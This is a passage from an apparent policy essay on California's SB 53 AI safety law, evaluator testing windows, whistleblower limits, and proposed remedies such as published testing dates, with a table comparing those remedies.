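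Under the law, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. For each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a major model.

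A developer can meet all these duties without revealing that its evaluators had three days to test a model. An employee could reveal it, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) explains that late amendments narrowed the group of whistleblowers the law protects. The law mainly covers staff whose job is to manage critical safety risks, so an engineer who happened to see a test dropped might not qualify.

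*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), examines how California should carry out SB 53. It recommends strengthening the network of organisations that can assess models, making sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research. It treats the law as a way to collect evidence for later rules. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. California may soon go beyond disclosure. On 18 November the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

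Developers could also publish testing dates, which would take little effort. They could do so 30 days after launch, when the dates would no longer reveal a launch plan, and each evaluator could confirm its own. Researchers could then measure testing windows without piecing them together from footnotes and leaks, and evaluators could more easily ask a developer for the three weeks that a competitor had allowed.

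Dates alone can make testing look better than it was, because a developer could give outside evaluators an old checkpoint a month early, or avoid reporting a short testing window by inviting no one. The entry should therefore state which version was tested, which tests were left unfinished and, if no outsiders took part, why. Publicity may not change much by itself. The Belfer Center found no specific and proportionate public response to most of the significant risks that evaluators had already reported.

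### Choosing a remedy

Some of these remedies depend on others. If developers must complete a list of tests before release but there are too few evaluators, a queue forms, and a long queue gives developers a reason to ask for fewer required tests. Staged release works only if monitoring is good enough to detect the first case of harm, and it doesn't address the risks from staff using a model for months before its release.

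| Cause | Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried decisions | Completion rule | None if tests go well; an open-ended delay if they don't | The list may omit the real danger |
| Hurried decisions | Outside power to delay | Low, apart from the delays | Warnings may not reach the person who holds it |
| Workload | More evaluators | Teams with spare time between launches | Some work cannot go faster |
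| Crowded launches | Booked slots and a second review | Slower wide release | Pressure to confirm the first decision |
| Tests tied to launches | Testing during training; regular risk reports | Steady work for staff | Models change between tests and reports |
| Dangers that appear in use | Staged release, monitoring, retesting, incident reports | Computing power, privacy and some harm to early users | No help once harm is irreversible |
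| Rivalry | A common legal standard | Slower products and years of politics | Rivals outside the law |
| Secrecy | Published testing dates | Very low | A long window may contain little testing |
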